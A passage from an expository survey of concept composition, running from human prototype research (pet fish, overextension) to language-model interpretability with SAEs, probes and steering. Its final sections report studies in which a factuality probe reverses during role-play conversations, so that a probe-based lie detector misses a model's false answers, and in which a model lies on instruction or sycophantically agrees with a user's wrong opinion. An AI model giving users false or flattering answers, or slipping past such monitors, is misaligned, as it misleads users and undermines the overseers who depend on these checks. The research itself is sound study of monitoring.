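4. Drop the properties whose average weight is low.
5. Use general knowledge to look for conflicts, and remove or add properties until the result is coherent.
6. Recall actual examples of the combination, and possibly add some of their properties.

The first four steps are the kind of rule Fodor and Lepore ask for, but the last two aren't, because they use information that is in neither concept.

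Pooling produces overextension even without steps 5 and 6. Suppose concepts A and B each have three equally important properties, and an item needs any two of a concept's three to belong to it. The combination then has six properties, and it is natural to require four of them.

| | A properties | B properties | In A? | In B? | In "A that is B"? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Item 1 | 2 | 2 | yes | yes | yes (4 of 6) |
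| Item 2 | 3 | 1 | yes | no | yes (4 of 6) |

Item 2 isn't a B, but its extra A property makes up for the missing B property. Requiring five properties instead would exclude item 2, but also item 1, which belongs to both categories. So no cutoff on the total selects exactly the items in both, as logic requires.

More generally, let a and b be an item's scores on the two concepts, with thresholds s and t. Logically, an item belongs to the conjunction only if a ≥ s and b ≥ t, but pooling requires only a + b ≥ s + t. Any item that meets both separate thresholds also meets the pooled one, but an item can meet the pooled threshold while missing one of the separate ones. The simple model therefore predicts overextension but never the opposite error. This fits Hampton's results fairly well if the 11% of opposite errors come from people changing their minds about borderline activities.

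Pooling properties can still follow the logical rule exactly if each concept has one property that is enough for membership and all its other properties together aren't. A bachelor who is a doctor, for example, has to be both a bachelor and a doctor. Categories with clear definitions should therefore show much less overextension.

### Pet birds

Hampton examined the properties themselves in a 1987 study. Different groups of people listed properties of a concept such as "pets", of another such as "birds", and of the two combinations. New groups then rated how important each property was, on a scale from necessary to impossible. A property's importance for the two parts predicted its importance for the combination with a correlation of about 0.8, close to the ratings' reliability of 0.85. So most of a combination's prototype seems to come from its parts.

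The exceptions make prototypes non-compositional in the strict sense. Pet birds lose some properties of pets, such as being cuddly, and some properties of birds, such as flying south in winter. They also gain *emergent* properties, which neither pets nor birds typically have, such as living in cages. People even judged that talking is impossible for birds but possible for pet birds.

Memory could explain the cages, since most people have seen a pet bird in one. But emergent properties also appear in combinations that nobody has seen. When Hampton asked people to imagine a fruit that is also a kind of furniture, one person suggested a couch made from a banana that would have to grow very large and ripen very slowly. Neither "fruit" nor "furniture" includes slow ripening, so the person must have worked out that a couch that rots quickly would be of little use.

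Coecke and Lewis argue that a fixed rule can explain pet fish. In one version, each concept is a list of weights for properties such as "scaly" and "lives in the sea", and the rule multiplies the weights of "pet" and "fish" property by property. Pets don't live in the sea, so that property has a weight of 0 in "pet" and therefore in "pet fish", although most fish live there. With invented weights, the goldfish's cosine similarity is 0.73 to "pet", 0.60 to "fish" and 0.94 to "pet fish".

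This works because the rule uses the whole lists, not just the goldfish's two scores. But the list for "pet" already contains the knowledge that some pets are fish, because Coecke and Lewis made it by adding up the weights of a dog, a cat and a goldfish. If the goldfish is left out of that sum, "pet" has no weight on "scaly", and the goldfish's similarity to "pet fish" is only 0.60. A small weight on "scaly" is enough, even if it doesn't come from including the goldfish. Their separate list for "pet" as a noun gives "scaly" a weight of 0.2, and multiplying that list by the one for "fish" gives a similarity of 0.91.

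So a rule can produce the pet fish effect if the parts contain the right information. But multiplication can't produce cages, because a property with zero weight in both lists also has zero weight in their product. The same is true of the averages in Hampton's third step.

### What each side has to concede

Hampton and Jönsson concede that prototypes aren't strictly compositional, because the parts of a complex concept and the way they combine determine its content only "together with general knowledge". They also recognise that nobody has a good theory of general knowledge, so a model that relies too heavily on it no longer predicts anything. The composite model largely avoids this problem because its predictions about overextension don't depend on general knowledge.

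Fodor and Lepore's side has to concede that people's judgments about combinations often and systematically break the logical rule. Their preferred theory, atomism, doesn't predict this. Atomists can say that people first combine the concepts and then use general knowledge to decide what falls under the result. But then both sides need general knowledge, and they disagree mainly about whether it shapes the combined concept or is applied afterwards. Data on which items people accept can't easily settle that.

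Premise 2 is also questionable. According to Hampton and Jönsson, productivity requires only a rule that people can reapply to its own results, as in "apartment dog", "apartment dog coat" and "apartment dog coat cleaner". A prototype model can have such a rule even if people use general knowledge each time they apply it.

Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Review of Jerry A. Fodor's Concepts Where Cognitive Science Went Wrong*, find two further assumptions in the argument. One is that a concept is nothing but a prototype. If a concept also has a core, as Osherson and Smith suggested, only the cores need to compose. The other is that a complex concept must have the same kind of structure as its parts. Fodor's own theory doesn't meet this requirement, because it explains what "dog" refers to by a causal connection with dogs, but what "dog owner" refers to by a rule for combining the parts.

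The argument seems to succeed against the claim that concepts are only prototypes. It is much weaker against the claim that prototypes are part of a concept, or that people often use them to decide what belongs to a category. Defenders who fall back on these weaker claims still have to say what the core of a concept is, and Laurence and Margolis suspect that it is an atom.

### Two predictions for language models

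Like the extensional route, a researcher who records the activity of a "pet" unit and a "fish" unit has only two scores to work with. If units are like prototypes, the prediction is that no formula will combine these scores into a reliable measure of whether the model is representing a pet fish. The model itself isn't limited to the two scores, so it could still represent pet fish perfectly well.

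The other prediction is that models make human-like errors when they combine concepts. If a model pools prototypes, it should accept chess as "a sport which is also a game" more readily than as "a sport". Its acceptance rate for the combined category should be closer to the average of the rates for the two separate categories than to the lower of them. The errors should be most common for items that are very typical of one category and just outside the other.

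The two predictions are compatible, because one is about units and the other is about what the model does. They can also be hard to tell apart, since a researcher can create overextension by accident. Suppose that one linear probe detects pets when w₁·h > s, and another detects fish when w₂·h > t. It is tempting to add the two directions to get a probe for pet fish:

(w₁ + w₂)·h > s + t

This again applies the pooled rule, under which an activation that passes the pet threshold by 3 but misses the fish threshold by 1 counts as a pet fish, regardless of how the model uses that activation.

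Familiar phrases are a poor test of either prediction. A model has probably read about pet fish many times and could have learned about them directly, as people do when they remember examples. *Word meaning in minds and machines* (Lake and Murphy, 2020) lists understanding new combinations, such as "apple train", among five basic abilities that any theory of word meaning should explain. New combinations would also help because models learn from text written by people who overextend, so a model that accepts chess as a sport that is also a game may only be repeating what people say about chess.

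## When two units are active together, does the model represent their combination?

If a "Nigeria" unit and an "official language" unit are both active, a researcher can often predict that the model will answer "English". But a list of active units leaves out how the concepts are related. In several experiments, the model's representation of a combination also contained something that was not in the representations of its parts.

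### The additive assumption

In the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, activations are weighted sums of concept directions. If this holds and the directions are nearly at right angles, the concepts barely affect each other's scores, so a list of the active units should give the combined meaning.

The trouble is that a sum has no order. A scene with a red square and a blue triangle gives

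h = red + square + blue + triangle

and a scene with a blue square and a red triangle gives exactly the same sum. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, use the example of a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck. Better probes or wider SAEs wouldn't help here, because no method can separate two scenes that have the same activation.

Language models avoid part of this problem because they compute a separate activation for each token. In "a red square and a blue triangle", attention can add "red" to the activation at "square" and "blue" to the one at "triangle", so someone who reads the units token by token may see the right pairs. The problem comes back when a single activation has to summarise a whole sentence. Many researchers take activations at such a point, for example at the final full stop or the last token of a prompt.

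### How a model could keep the pairs apart

Wattenberg and Viégas collect several mechanisms that would preserve the relation. The simplest uses two fixed matrices, A for whatever is on top and B for whatever is underneath:

- duck on capybara: A·duck + B·capybara
- capybara on duck: A·capybara + B·duck

The sums now differ, and the dot product of the activation with the direction A·duck shows whether the duck is on top. Attention similarly multiplies information from other tokens by a matrix before adding it.

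An SAE trained on such activations would probably find two directions for ducks, A·duck and B·duck, which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features. Both would activate on passages about ducks, so both might get the label "duck". A reader could then recover the relation from which units were active, but not from their labels.

Echo features could also make the best direction for detecting a concept differ from the best direction for steering it. Sadeghi and Becker later measured such a difference for truthfulness and sentiment. This is only weak evidence for echo features, because variation in activations within each group could produce the same difference.

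A model could also give every pair of concepts its own direction. 1,000 concepts form a million ordered pairs, most of which would be too rare for an SAE to learn. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that "inspiring" and "architecture" might each be common enough to get a feature when "inspiring architecture" is not.

Finally, a model could link two tokens by reference. Part of their activations might match, as two related database records share an ID number. The matching part would be arbitrary, so no label would fit it. Or one token's activation might contain the other's position.

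When Wattenberg and Viégas wrote, echo features were still a conjecture, but IDs and pointers already had some experimental support in language models. For example, a 2023 study by Feng and Steinhardt had found ID-like vectors.

### Swapping countries and questions

The best evidence that units combine predictably comes from Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They asked Gemma 2 2B questions that join a concept to a relation, such as the capital (relation) of China (concept).

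For each prompt, they kept the five most active SAE features at every token and layer. They linked features in neighbouring layers if their activity across the prompt correlated above 0.9, and dropped features active on more than 1% of ordinary text. This left small groups of linked features, including one for China and one for capitals. They then set some groups to zero and amplified others. For example, when they asked for the capital of China but replaced the China group with the Nigeria group and the capital group with the language group, the model answered "English".

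These are the average success rates:

| Groups replaced | Country facts | Word translation | Verb changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept only | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation only | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

If the two replacements failed independently, the success rates for both together would be about 89%, 74% and 11%. The actual rate was no lower than this for country facts, but about ten points lower for translation. The average for verbs combines very different results. Steering towards the first letter of another verb worked 79% of the time, but steering towards its synonym, antonym or past tense almost never worked.

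This is strong evidence that the model stores countries and relations separately enough to exchange them, but weaker evidence that one can read a combination from a list of labels. Deng and colleagues found the automated labels unreliable. No group from the prompts about Spain had a label that mentioned Spain, and some groups for the word "beautiful" included features about Scotland. The researchers picked the country groups partly by checking which ones changed the answer in the expected way.

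The task also needs little binding, because "Nigeria" and "language" fit together in only one sensible way, while "John", "Mary" and "loves" fit together in more than one. And the model had already learned all the answers, so the intervention may have retrieved a stored fact instead of composing a new representation. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that systematic behaviour alone doesn't establish systematic representations, since a model can often succeed by a shortcut.

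### Autoencoders that learn pairs

SAEs may not even find the parts. Suppose that every activation is the sum of one colour direction and one shape direction, each of length 1 and at right angles. An SAE with four features can rebuild all four combinations of two colours and two shapes perfectly in two ways:

| Features | Active on a red square | Total activity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| red; blue; square; triangle | red, square | 1 + 1 = 2 |
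| red square; red triangle; blue square; blue triangle | red square | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

The sparsity penalty therefore favours the pairs. In toy experiments on data like this, autoencoders mostly learned pairs, even when the strengths of the two parts varied independently. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom give this failure to recover the parts as a reason to be surprised when real SAEs recover them.

One objection is that the toy data make the pairs as natural as the parts. If a colour never appears without a shape, the data give no reason to treat "red" as more basic than "red square". The number of features needed for pairs also grows faster than the number needed for parts. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 features for the parts but 100 for the pairs. Real text mentions many red things that aren't squares, so the toy result applies best to parts that nearly always occur together.

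For familiar phrases, however, the effect may resemble absorption. A wide SAE with a "pet fish" feature can activate fewer features by leaving "pet" and "fish" off. The researcher would then see the combination without its parts, whereas a rare phrase would appear in the same SAE only as its parts.

### Starbucks

*PolySAE* is an attempt to let an SAE have both. In *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026), the example is "Starbucks", which isn't just a star plus coffee. A standard SAE must either give Starbucks its own feature or treat it as a passage that happens to involve both. The new design adds a term for each pair of active features:

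ĥ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ + κ Σ fᵢfⱼdᵢⱼ

Here fᵢ is the activity of feature i, dᵢⱼ is an extra direction for features i and j together, and κ is a learned weight. (A further term does the same for triples.)

The learned strength of these pair terms had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often the two features occur together, whereas the covariance between features in a standard SAE had a correlation of 0.82. So the pair terms aren't just a record of which words appear together. GPT-4o mini rated 12% of 70,000 pair terms as very close to the compound concept that their two features suggest.

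But the extra terms didn't generally improve the reconstruction. The error was higher than a standard SAE's in seven of twelve comparisons, lower in three and equal in two. If much of the activation came from pairwise interactions, a model that includes them should fit better.

Koromilas and colleagues also tested steering in GPT-2 Small on 27 compound concepts, with twelve prompts each. Adding the directions for "Canada" and "oil" made the model complete a sentence about a controversial pipeline with "Keystone". Steering raised the intended word in the model's ranking in 71% of the 324 cases and lowered it in only three. The new SAE's directions worked better than a standard SAE's for 21 of the 27 concepts.

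This experiment used the sum dᵢ + dⱼ without the pair direction dᵢⱼ, so it shows that adding two well-chosen directions can evoke a compound, at least when the prompt already suggests the compound. The sum was still far from the compound's own difference-in-means direction, with an average cosine of 0.37 (0.31 for the standard SAE).

### Features that need their neighbours

Clarke and colleagues searched GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B for SAE features that are active on the same tokens more often than chance. One cluster in GPT-2 Small has eight features for days of the week, seven of which respond to one day each. The eighth is active alongside the others, where it seems to mark that the day's name has no space before it. This role is hard to guess from the eighth feature alone, because its top examples make it look like another Tuesday feature.

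In a cluster in Gemma 2 2B, by contrast, the activity of two features predicts their combined meaning fairly smoothly. The cluster responds to the word "of" in phrases about amounts, and includes one feature for "some of" and another for "all of". The phrase tends to be something like "many of" when the "some of" feature is more active, and "almost all of" when the "all of" feature is more active.

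A third kind of cluster forms on ambiguous words. In "how I train you", "how" could introduce a question or a statement, and the features for its different uses are active together. This complicates any readout of combinations, because two active units can mean either that both concepts apply or that the model hasn't resolved which one does.

Clarke and colleagues found that most features in these clusters still made sense individually, and that clusters became smaller and rarer in wider SAEs. So the weekday case shows that a label can leave out a feature's role in a combination, but it doesn't show that this is common.

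### Measuring what the parts leave out

For words in grammatical classes, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured how much of a representation the parts fail to explain. They took words that occur in two classes, such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb, and averaged a model's activations for each word in each class. They then split each average into four terms:

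average for word i in class c = overall average + word effect + class effect + interaction

The interaction is whatever remains after adding the other three. Here is an invented example for a single number in the activation:

| | As a noun | As a verb | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| walk | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| cook | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Average** | **4** | **6** | **5** |

"Walk" is 2 above the overall average of 5 and verbs are 1 above it, so addition predicts 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 for "walk" as a verb. The real value is 9, so the interaction is 1.

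Houghton and colleagues applied this to six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, using 78 words for noun versus verb and 49 nouns for subject versus object. These are the shares of each effect, over the six models:

| Effect | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word | 66–85% | 83–90% |
| Class | 4–8% | 5–10% |
| Interaction | 10–24% | 5–9% |

Addition therefore accounts for most of the structure. The interaction makes up an even smaller share, 2–8%, of the total variation between individual tokens, most of which depends on the particular context.

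The comparison with the class effect matters more, though, for someone looking for a "verb" unit. A difference-in-means direction for verbs, averaged over many words, captures the class effect. But the interaction is larger, so for a typical word this direction misses more of the change from noun to verb than it captures. After the researchers removed the shared class direction, probes could still tell noun and verb uses of the same word apart with 90–94% accuracy in the two models they tested.

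A combination can produce an interaction without having a special meaning. Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial languages. Where the language was purely additive, networks with a non-linear step still developed a detectable interaction in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The interaction was tiny, with a median share of about 0.6% in the widest networks, so this effect alone is unlikely to explain the 10–24% in language models.

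### Adjectives, nouns and emergent properties

A noun's grammatical class is a fairly simple kind of combination. Compound words such as "bookstore" and "hotdog" are closer to "pet fish". In *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025) used 8,956 of them to test models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI that turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search. Adding the vectors for a compound's two parts, such as "book" and "store", gave a vector whose cosine with the compound's own vector was 0.77 on average. A fitted linear formula reached 0.87. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry, which works for Coecke and Lewis's lists of properties, gave a cosine close to zero, which isn't surprising because a single entry in these vectors doesn't stand for a property such as "scaly".

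Addition worked just as well for invented compounds such as "zoodough". Nagar and colleagues think this suggests that composition comes from the models' architecture. It could also mean that the vector for an unfamiliar compound mostly reflects the two words visible in its spelling. Either way, a good match between whole vectors doesn't show whether two particular units predict the compound.

*Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested whether language models capture what an adjective-noun phrase implies. For example, a runner who sets a new record sets a record, but an alleged thief may not be a thief. A small elephant is an elephant and an animal, but not a small animal. Linear probes on the hidden activations of twelve models recovered such inferences better than chance, but the models' own answers were erratic.

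Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models represent composition but often fail to use it. That contrast may be partly an artefact. Three models scored exactly 78.49 on one test, and several scored exactly 33.33 on another, as would be expected if each model gave the same answer to every item. The probes also took the whole activation as input, so they may have learned which phrases permit the inference without combining an adjective unit with a noun unit.

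Emergent properties would be the hardest test for addition, because neither part supplies them. *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?* (2025) found that models had more trouble producing a phrase's emergent properties than the properties it cancels, and tended to give properties they associated with the separate words instead. People did better than the models on emergent properties and worse on cancelled ones. These results come from the written answers of models that are now old. Nobody seems to have published a test for emergent properties in hidden activations.

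### Adding two steering directions

Steering offers another way to test addition. If v₁ and v₂ are two directions of length 1, then adding both moves the activation along v₁ by

(v₁ + v₂)·v₁ = 1 + v₁·v₂

Adding a second direction doesn't change the first one's effect if the two are at right angles. In one set of tone directions, *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine of −0.45 between "concise" and "expert" and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic". If "concise" and "expert" were added at equal strength, the push along each would fall to 0.55 times its strength alone. For "casual" and "empathetic", it would rise to 1.46 times.

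Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, found that combining directions by addition can work well. They used one direction for answering in another language and one for being concise, and added each at the layer where it had worked best alone. Asked how vaccination protects people, a Llama model steered this way gave a very short answer in German. Combining directions became less reliable in later layers, where the two are further from perpendicular. Earlier attempts had mixed results, and at least one that summed several directions into a single vector mostly failed.

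A language and a length are easy to combine because every answer has both. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried something closer to a combined concept. They had a model play over 2,100 fictional characters and scored each one on eight personality traits. For a pair of traits, they ranked the characters by the sum of the two scores and computed a difference-in-means direction from the top ten and bottom ten. They then checked whether a weighted sum of the two single-trait directions could reproduce this joint direction.

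Across twelve pairs, the matching traits reconstructed the joint direction better than unrelated traits did, but they left a substantial part unaccounted for. Some of that remainder is probably noise, because each group had only ten characters. The ranking also follows the pooled rule behind overextension, so the joint direction may come partly from characters who don't clearly have both traits.

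*Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) replaces addition with a geometric "and", which keeps what two concepts' regions of activation space have in common. This steered the model towards both concepts when they were views on abortion and on LGBTQ rights, whose regions overlap considerably. It is less promising for concepts like "pet" and "fish", whose regions might share very little even though an animal can be both.

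### How to run the pet fish test

Nobody seems to have run the pet fish test on model units. It needs texts that separate a pet fish from a pet and a fish that merely appear together:

| Text | Pet? | Fish? | Pet fish? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She fed her goldfish. | yes | yes | yes |
| She fed her dog some salmon. | yes | yes | no |
| She fed her dog. | yes | no | no |
| She cooked some salmon. | no | yes | no |

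A researcher would find a "pet" unit and a "fish" unit using texts without any pet fish, and record their activity a and b at the end of each sentence. A separate probe, trained on pet fish, would give a score c for the combination. The test is whether one formula, such as the one Hampton fitted to people's ratings,

c = β₀ + β₁a + β₂b + β₃ab

also predicts c for pairs of concepts that played no part in fitting the weights. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, hold out combinations of attributes in a similar way to test whether whole vectors add up.

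The first two texts are the most informative. If a and b are about the same in both but c differs, no formula that uses only the two units can predict c. If the formula fails but a probe on the whole activation succeeds, then the model represents the combination, but it can't be read from the two units alone.

The test should also use other combinations, since pet fish are familiar and not the best example of the effect. Murphy's 1988 study of 18 adjective-noun phrases, which Lake and Murphy describe, would add examples of emergent properties, such as empty stores losing money.

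The last step would be to steer the model with the sum of the "pet" and "fish" directions and ask it to name an animal. If the sum represents the combined concept, goldfish should become more likely, but dogs and salmon should not. If it only steers the model towards each part separately, all three should become more likely.

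## Does a unit keep its meaning when the context changes?

A unit doesn't always keep its meaning when the context changes. In one model, a direction that had separated true answers from false ones ranked some false answers above true ones by the end of a conversation. Directions that promote a concept in one sentence also often have little effect on it in another. Psychologists found similar shifts in human concepts decades ago, and still disagree about how much of a concept stays the same across contexts.

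### Cups, bowls and ducks

In the 1970s the linguist William Labov showed people drawings of cup-like containers and asked what they were. The answers changed gradually from "cup" to "bowl" as the containers got wider. *Sémantique distributionnelle*, a course handout from Université Sorbonne Nouvelle, illustrates that people were also more likely to call the same container a bowl if it had food in it. In a passage quoted in *Word Meanings*, Labov remarked that words shift, and that the objects they have to fit shift even faster.

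A prototype theorist could treat the food as one more property in the weighted sum. The results of Roth and Shoben (1983) are harder to explain this way, because a duck has the same properties in every sentence. People in their experiment read that Mary watched a bird all day, saw a bird swimming, or looked at a bird on a telephone wire. They then read "Mary was very fond of ducks." According to *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination* (Medin and Shoben, 1988), people read this second sentence fastest after the swimming bird and slowest after the bird on the wire. Typical birds had an advantage over atypical ones only after the neutral sentence, in which Mary watched a bird all day.

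In *Context Effects on the Representation of Meaning*, Roth (1980) concluded that context determines the whole ranking of how well examples fit a category word. People rated how well various examples fit the word in a given sentence. The ratings were graded, as they are without any context, but they couldn't be explained by assuming that readers take the example the sentence most strongly suggests, such as one particular bird, as the prototype and compare the others with it. In another experiment, an example's ordinary typicality had no effect on how quickly people decided whether the word could refer to it.

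Rankings are less stable than they look even without a context. In Rosch's data, the average ratings of two halves of the sample correlated at .97 or better, but Barsalou (1987), in *The Instability of Graded Structure*, points out that such figures compare group averages. The ratings of two individuals correlate at only about 0.5. These numbers are compatible. If any two people's ratings correlate at r, the averages of two groups of n people should correlate at

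nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With about 104 people in each half, as in Rosch's study, a correlation of 0.5 between individuals gives a correlation of 0.99 between the halves, and even 0.24 would give 0.97. We can therefore infer little about whether individuals agree from near-perfect agreement between groups.

Some of the variation is systematic. Barsalou and Sewell (1984) asked American students to rate examples from the point of view of someone else, such as a French person, a business person or a hippie. According to Medin and Shoben, students who took the same point of view agreed with each other, but there was little agreement between points of view.

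Barsalou also studied categories that people make up for a purpose, such as things to save from a burning house. Children and photo albums have few properties in common, and most people have never needed a stored summary of what to save. They can still say that a photo album is a better example than a doormat.

Context clearly changes which members of a category people treat as good examples, but in Hampton's 2006 experiments it didn't change how vague categories such as sport and fish were.

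### A dilemma for prototypes

This creates a dilemma for prototype theory. A fixed prototype gives the same ranking in every sentence, so it cannot explain the shift towards ducks. If people instead build a new prototype each time, the theory can fit any ranking after the fact, but it is unclear why two thoughts about birds involve the same concept.

Casasanto and Lupyan (2011), in *Ad hoc cognition*, suggest that the stability of concepts may be an illusion, and that people construct all their concepts and word meanings afresh at each use. Athanasopoulos, Flecken and Vanek (2026) trace this view to Barsalou's work on categories made up for a purpose. Hernández-Conde (2017), in *Life Cycle of a Concept in the Ad Hoc Cognition Framework*, proposes a way to keep some stability by distinguishing two things that people call a concept: what a person stores, which can be fairly stable, and what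 the person constructs from it on a given occasion, which depends on the context.

Language models have a similar division between their weights, which stay the same throughout a conversation, and their activations, which they compute anew for every token. A researcher chooses a unit's direction v and threshold once, then applies them to activations that vary with context.

A fixed direction can give the right answer in different contexts if attention adjusts the activation to each one. For example, attention might move the activation for "squid" towards the "fish" side of the direction in a recipe and away from it in a biology text. The direction fails if the context also changes what its two sides stand for, because a high score then means something different in the text at hand than it did in the texts the researcher used to find the unit.

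### Opposite day

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this for factuality, mainly in the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's open-weight model Gemma 3. They found the direction as follows:

1. They used a language model to write yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and balanced them so that "yes" was the true answer as often as "no".
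2. They gave Gemma every question with each of the two answers, and recorded the activation at the answer.
3. They trained a logistic probe on 90% of the questions to tell true answers from false ones, and kept the other 10% for testing.

The balance matters because the probe can't succeed by detecting the word "yes". To summarise how well the direction separates the answers in a given context, they add up, over all questions q,

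margin = Σ [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)]

where φ is the probe's score before its conversion to a probability. Suppose that the true answer to a question scores 2 and the false answer −3. The question then adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 2, it adds −3. A negative margin means that, overall, the direction ranks false answers above true ones. A change that raises or lowers all scores equally doesn't affect the margin, although it could push answers across a fixed threshold.

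In the first context, a very short script, the user announces that today is opposite day and asks for the opposite of the real answer to every question. Two examples with wrong answers follow. After the announcement, the direction was much worse at separating true from false answers. After the examples, it ranked false answers above true ones. A direction for ethical versus unethical answers also reversed, and both results held in another model, Qwen3 14B.

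In ordinary conversations, the true answer is also the one the model is supposed to give, and nothing in the probe's training data separated the two. The probe may therefore have learned to detect the answer the model is supposed to give, just as a bird probe may learn to detect trees. If so, the unit's meaning never changed, but "factual" was the wrong label for it. This seems more plausible than a change in what Gemma holds true about sound in a vacuum.

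Lampinen and colleagues then added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data. The resulting direction marks true answers whether or not it is opposite day, and they used it in their other experiments.

### Conversations about chakras and consciousness

Even this more robust direction reversed during longer conversations. In one, an AI discusses whether it is conscious. In another, an AI describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually presents itself as a god. Other models had produced both conversations, and the researchers replayed them to Gemma as though Gemma had written the AI's side.

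For general facts, the margin stayed roughly the same throughout. For questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), the margin became negative. This reversal also appeared when the researchers had a similar conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself, so it wasn't due to Gemma processing someone else's words.

Gemma's own answers changed in much the same way. These are the shares of questions that it answered correctly:

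| Questions about | No earlier conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| general facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| the model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

After the chakras conversation, Gemma got every question about chakras wrong. A lie detector based on the direction would have missed these errors, because the wrong answers now scored as factual.

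The direction also reversed in the chakras conversation, which mostly avoids the objection that nobody knows whether a model has experiences.

The stability of general facts may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose which layer to use partly by checking where the probe still classified general facts correctly in these same conversations. But the pattern was similar across the later layers, so this choice can't explain much of the difference.

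Three further results help to explain the reversal. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, the margin went back and forth as the speaker changed. When the researchers added a final exchange to the chakras conversation in which the model criticises its earlier answers, the margin partly recovered. Stories had much less effect than conversations. The margin hardly changed after the model told a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and it changed only somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model also named Gemma.

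The experiments cover only a few conversations. Model size also seems to matter, since the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed a somewhat weaker reversal and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change.

### Meaning, belief or role?

A reversed score could come from at least three kinds of change. Here is what each would mean after the chakras conversation, taking a model's "belief" to be what it treats as true whichever part it plays:

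| What changed | What the direction now marks | What one would expect to find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the direction's meaning | something other than truth | a new probe, trained inside such conversations, recovers the true answers |
| the model's belief | truth, as the model now sees it | the reversal persists when the speaker changes, and no probe recovers the old answers |
| the model's role | what the character it is playing holds true | the reversal comes and goes with the character |

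General facts kept their positions along the direction, which rules out a wholesale change in its meaning. The two-sided argument counts against a lasting change in belief, since a model that had become convinced of its own consciousness shouldn't change its mind whenever the other side speaks. The stories suggest that reading about a topic isn't enough to cause the change, and that it matters whether the model has been playing a role. Lampinen and colleagues therefore favour the role-play explanation.

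If they are right, the direction may have kept a single meaning. The label "what the current character holds true" would fit general facts, which the character still accepts, as well as the chakras, the argument and opposite day, when the speaker knows the truth and says the opposite. But someone can always find a label that fits existing results. A fairer test would use a character who sells healing crystals but privately thinks they are useless. The direction should reverse if it marks what the character would say, but not if it marks what the character holds true.

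In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating knowledge from role by tracking how a model represents factuality across its layers. They computed one difference-in-means direction for true versus false statements when they told Llama 3.1 8B to be honest, and another when they told it to lie. Once the model separated true from false, the two directions were approximately parallel. From around layer 9, the "lying" direction rotated away from the "honest" one, becoming perpendicular to it and then nearly opposite.

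This suggests the model first works out the truth in the same way under both instructions, then converts it into the answer the instructions call for. The same turn appeared when the model had to agree with a user's wrong opinion or describe left and right from another person's viewpoint. It didn't appear in the same form when the model simply got facts wrong, where true and false statements were already harder to separate.

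If role-play worked like lying under instructions, the true answers in the chakras conversation should still score as true in the model's early layers. Lampinen and colleagues instead found the reversal as soon as the probe could detect factuality, about a third of the way through the model. But they measured activations at the answer, and the model could have done the conversion earlier, while processing the question. The two studies also used different models, and Yang and colleagues computed a new direction for each condition instead of keeping one fixed.

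So the data show whether a change is temporary or lasting, and whether it is general or limited to one topic. But we can't yet tell a change of role from a change in what the direction means for that topic. To do that, a researcher would have to train a new probe on true and false answers from many role-play conversations, then test it on topics and conversations left out of training.

### When a steering direction stops working

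Context can also change what a direction does. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction just before the answer that made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakras conversation, adding the same direction made "no" more likely. But its effect stayed much the same in the consciousness conversation, so a direction that keeps its effect in one long conversation may not keep it in another.

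Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain such differences with a formula. Let a concept's expression be the total probability P that the model gives to next tokens that express it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. A small step along a direction v changes the model's raw score for each token i by some amount Δzᵢ. The token's probability pᵢ then changes by approximately

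pᵢ(Δzᵢ − average Δz)

where the average weights every token by its probability. Now let rᵢ be 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others. Adding up the changes for the concept's tokens gives the covariance of r and Δz, which is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation:

change in P ≈ σ(Δz) × σ(r) × corr(r, Δz)

- *Capacity*, σ(Δz), is how much the step changes the output at all.
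- *Responsiveness*, σ(r), equals √(P(1 − P)). It is 0.5 when the concept's tokens have a total probability of 50%, but only 0.1 when they have 1%.
- *Alignment*, corr(r, Δz), is whether the step raises the scores of the concept's tokens in particular. If it is negative, the step suppresses the concept.

All three depend on the context. In "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the difference-in-means direction for green has an alignment of 0.88 at the word "green" but only 0.14 at the end. Adding the direction at "green" therefore affects whether the model writes "green" next about three times as much as adding it at the end, even though the word comes seven tokens earlier.

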